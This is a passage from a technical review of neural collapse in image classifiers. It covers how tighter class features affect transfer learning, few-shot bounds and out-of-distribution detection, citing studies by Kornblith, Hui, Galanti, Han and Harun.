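Every alternative loss separated the ImageNet classes more than softmax did, and all except squared error were significantly more accurate on ImageNet, by up to 0.9 points. But the frozen features were less useful on other datasets. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93. On the car dataset, accuracy fell from 60.3% with softmax to 15.3% with squared error.

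The losses differ in more than the geometry they produce, so varying the temperature of the cosine loss gives a cleaner comparison. Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.04 tightened the classes and increased ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6%, but average transfer accuracy fell from 76% to 70%. Raising it to 0.08 tightened the classes further and left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but the features became even less reusable, with transfer accuracy falling to 59%.

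Kornblith and colleagues describe the separated features as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images. When they trained a new ImageNet head on 40,000 images the networks had not seen, the more separated features did better. Slightly more separation helped on only one new dataset, a set of cat and dog breeds, and 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes.

Fine-tuning removed most of the differences. The best alternative loss beat softmax by only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The losses had mainly changed the last third of the network, and fine-tuning changes those layers substantially. Tight features therefore do the most harm when engineers reuse a network without retraining it.

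In *Rethinking compactness in deep neural networks* (2021), Chumachenko, Laakom and colleagues also found that networks with more compact classes did not necessarily perform better. They saw the variance within classes rise during training. This is the opposite of neural collapse, but it resembles the late fall in class separation that Kornblith and colleagues saw with softmax.

### Training images and test images

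Much of the argument about accuracy turns on which images have collapsed. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, separated three claims:

- Train collapse: as training continues, every training image of a class reaches the same point.
- Weak test collapse: every new image reaches one of K points, though perhaps the wrong one.
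- Strong test collapse: every new image reaches the point of its correct class.

Each kind of collapse must hold for a training set of any size. Only strong test collapse guarantees good accuracy on new images, and it is unrealistic because a network trained on ten images would have to place every future image correctly. Train collapse doesn't guarantee accuracy on new images, because a network could collapse its training set perfectly and place all other images at random.

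Hui and colleagues then trained ResNets, DenseNets and VGGs on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero. The trace ratio usually became very small on training images, but it stayed much larger on test images in every case.

Hui and colleagues also varied the amount of data. As the CIFAR-10 training set grew from 12,500 to 50,000 images, an 18-layer ResNet became less collapsed on its training images and more collapsed on test images. So the networks most collapsed on their training images had seen the least data and generalised worst. Hui and colleagues expect the differences on training images to disappear with unlimited training. They also warn against concluding that greater collapse on test images causes higher accuracy.

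### What collapse throws away

Hui and colleagues use an example to explain why collapse can harm reuse. Suppose a network learns to sort CIFAR-10 images into animals and objects, and collapses so completely that it maps every image to one of two points. Any classifier that uses those features can give only two answers, so it can label at most 20% of images correctly when asked for the original ten classes.

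They ran a milder version of this test by training networks to tell odd digits from even ones, or animals from vehicles, and saving copies along the way. They then fine-tuned each copy to recognise the individual digits or the eight kinds of animal and vehicle. The more collapsed copies ended up less accurate, but they had presumably also trained for longer, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of collapse.

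The result seems to conflict with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning erases such differences. This is probably because the new classes were subdivisions of the old ones, so the new task needed the distinctions that collapse removes. The fine-tuning sets were also small, with 500 digits and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, worked out which new classes should suffer. They analysed a two-layer network after one step of gradient descent. With two training classes, the step adds a component to the features that depends on one direction β, which points from the average input of one class towards the average input of the other. Each new class falls on one side or the other, depending on the sign of the dot product between β and its average input μ:

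- If two new classes lie far along β on opposite sides, their features move apart.
- If they lie on the same side, their features move together.
- If a class is perpendicular to β, training hardly changes its features, which stay close to their random starting values.

In the animals example, cats and horses lie on the same side. The features of a new class become more cohesive the further the class lies along β in either direction.

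One training step is far from neural collapse, but the predictions broadly held in practical settings, including datasets of cars, birds, products and clothes. New classes usually formed better clusters when they came from the same domain as the training classes. Adding more training classes improved the clusters only when the added classes were related to the new ones.

### When tight features carry over to new classes

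Galanti and colleagues made a more optimistic argument shortly before Hui's paper. They treat classes like data points, assuming that the training classes and the new classes are drawn at random from one large population. They proved that if the features of many training classes are tight, the features of new classes should be fairly tight too, and that the gap between the two shrinks as the number of training classes grows.

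Tight features in turn make it easy to learn new classes from a few examples. For a nearest-class-mean rule with K new classes and n examples of each, they proved that

expected error ≤ 16(K−1)(1 + 1/n) · CDNV.

This bound is very loose. With five classes and five examples each, it equals 76.8 times the CDNV, and random guessing has an error of 80%. The bound therefore guarantees better accuracy than guessing only if the CDNV is below about 0.01, which corresponds to a same-class angle of about 13 degrees. The paper's wide ResNet classified 74.7% of images correctly in this setting on a subset of ImageNet, with features of new classes much less tightly clustered than those of the training classes. The paper also derives far stronger bounds for features that follow a normal distribution.

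Their experiments also show why "more collapse" is ambiguous. As they increased the number of training classes from 5 to 60, the features of those classes became looser because the task was harder. The features of new classes became tighter, and accuracy on them rose. Whether looser or tighter features seem to transfer better therefore depends on which classes are measured.

Hui and colleagues objected that this is not test collapse as they define it, because the theory needs a growing number of training images. In *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022), Galanti and his co-authors conceded that their earlier assumptions about the features were hard to justify. They bounded the few-shot error directly, no longer claiming that collapse itself carries over to new classes, but described the new bounds as typically loose as well.

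The two groups' results are compatible because Galanti and colleagues assume that new classes come from the same population as the training classes. That assumption doesn't hold for Hui's subdivided classes, and it probably doesn't hold for many of the datasets Kornblith and colleagues used.

The features of new classes may not need to collapse in every direction. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) links few-shot accuracy in networks trained without labels to collapse along only the directions that affect the decision. Suppose two class means are a distance of 1 apart, and the features of each class scatter evenly over 1,024 dimensions with a total variance of 1. The same-class angle is about 78 degrees, far from collapse. But the standard deviation along the line between the means is only 1/32, so the midpoint is 16 standard deviations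 from either mean, and a classifier that uses the means would almost never make a mistake. This may be why the largest DINOv3 models classify 85% of ImageNet images correctly with same-class angles of about 70 degrees.

### Preventing collapse on purpose

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tested whether a network must collapse to be accurate. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with an added loss term that rewards a high CDNV. Scatter within classes grew relative to the distances between classes, and the angles between class means drifted away from the simplex, but training and validation accuracy were the same as in ordinary training. Collapse was therefore unnecessary for accuracy in this network, although a test on one architecture and ten classes cannot rule out a benefit elsewhere.

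They also studied a two-layer transformer that learned modular arithmetic. It memorised its training examples long before it could solve new ones, and its features began to tighten while it was still memorising. They argue that flatness, which measures how little the loss changes when the weights change slightly, is a better guide to accuracy on new data. When they pushed a 10-layer ResNet away from flat solutions throughout training, its validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 60%, compared with 78% at best.

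### Recognising unfamiliar images

A deployed classifier also receives images that belong to none of its classes, and it should reject them. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse helps with rejection but harms transfer, so one set of features cannot serve both. They split the network into a main encoder and a small projector that follows it. The encoder has a loss term that pushes neighbouring features apart, while the projector's weights are fixed as simplex ETFs to encourage collapse.

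The table shows their results for a 17-layer VGG trained on 100 ImageNet classes, averaged over eight other datasets. A lower value of the original covariance measure means more collapse. The last column is the share of unfamiliar images that the network accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Features | Covariance measure | Error on training classes (test images) | Error on new classes | Unfamiliar images accepted |
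|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.77 | 12.2% | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| Modified network, encoder | 2.18 | 15.5% | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| Modified network, projector | 0.39 | 12.6% | 66.4% | 65.1% |

Within the modified network, the looser features transferred better and the tighter ones detected unfamiliar images better. An 18-layer ResNet and a small vision transformer showed the same pattern. The ordinary VGG was more collapsed than the modified encoder but still accepted more unfamiliar images, so the degree of collapse alone does not determine how well a network detects them.

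Changing one component at a time gives more specific evidence. Replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation, which does not depend on the other images in the batch, made the VGG's encoder less collapsed (1.40 to 2.18). Its error on new classes fell from 52.0% to 41.9%, while its error on training classes hardly changed. Keeping the projector fixed instead of training it increased collapse (0.50 to 0.39) and cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 74.0% to 65.1%.

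The study varied size only in the projector. A projector with one layer instead of two was slightly more collapsed (0.38) but accepted 87.4% of unfamiliar images. A wider projector had the lowest covariance measure (0.32), though its extra dimensions may account for part of that. It accepted 69.7% of unfamiliar images, which is also worse than the standard projector. Harun and colleagues also trained larger ResNets and vision transformers, but neither they nor Han and colleagues ran a controlled sweep of width or depth. These experiments change the geometry at a fixed size, so they cannot show how much of a larger network's advantage comes from its geometry.

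Other researchers think collapse makes detection worse. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that collapse concentrates features in so few directions that the network can no longer detect simple geometric structures in unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Haas and colleagues as evidence that nearly collapsed features make unfamiliar images harder to separate, and that scaling features to a fixed length partly corrects this. Harun and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that fixing the length causes collapse and so improves detection. In their test, fixing the length of the projector's features increased collapse, and the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar fell from 68.9% to 65.1%.

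The disagreement may depend on where the network maps unfamiliar images. Tight clusters leave empty space between them, so an image mapped there is easy to reject. But if the network maps every input onto one of its K points, as in weak test collapse, an unfamiliar image has the same features as a familiar one.
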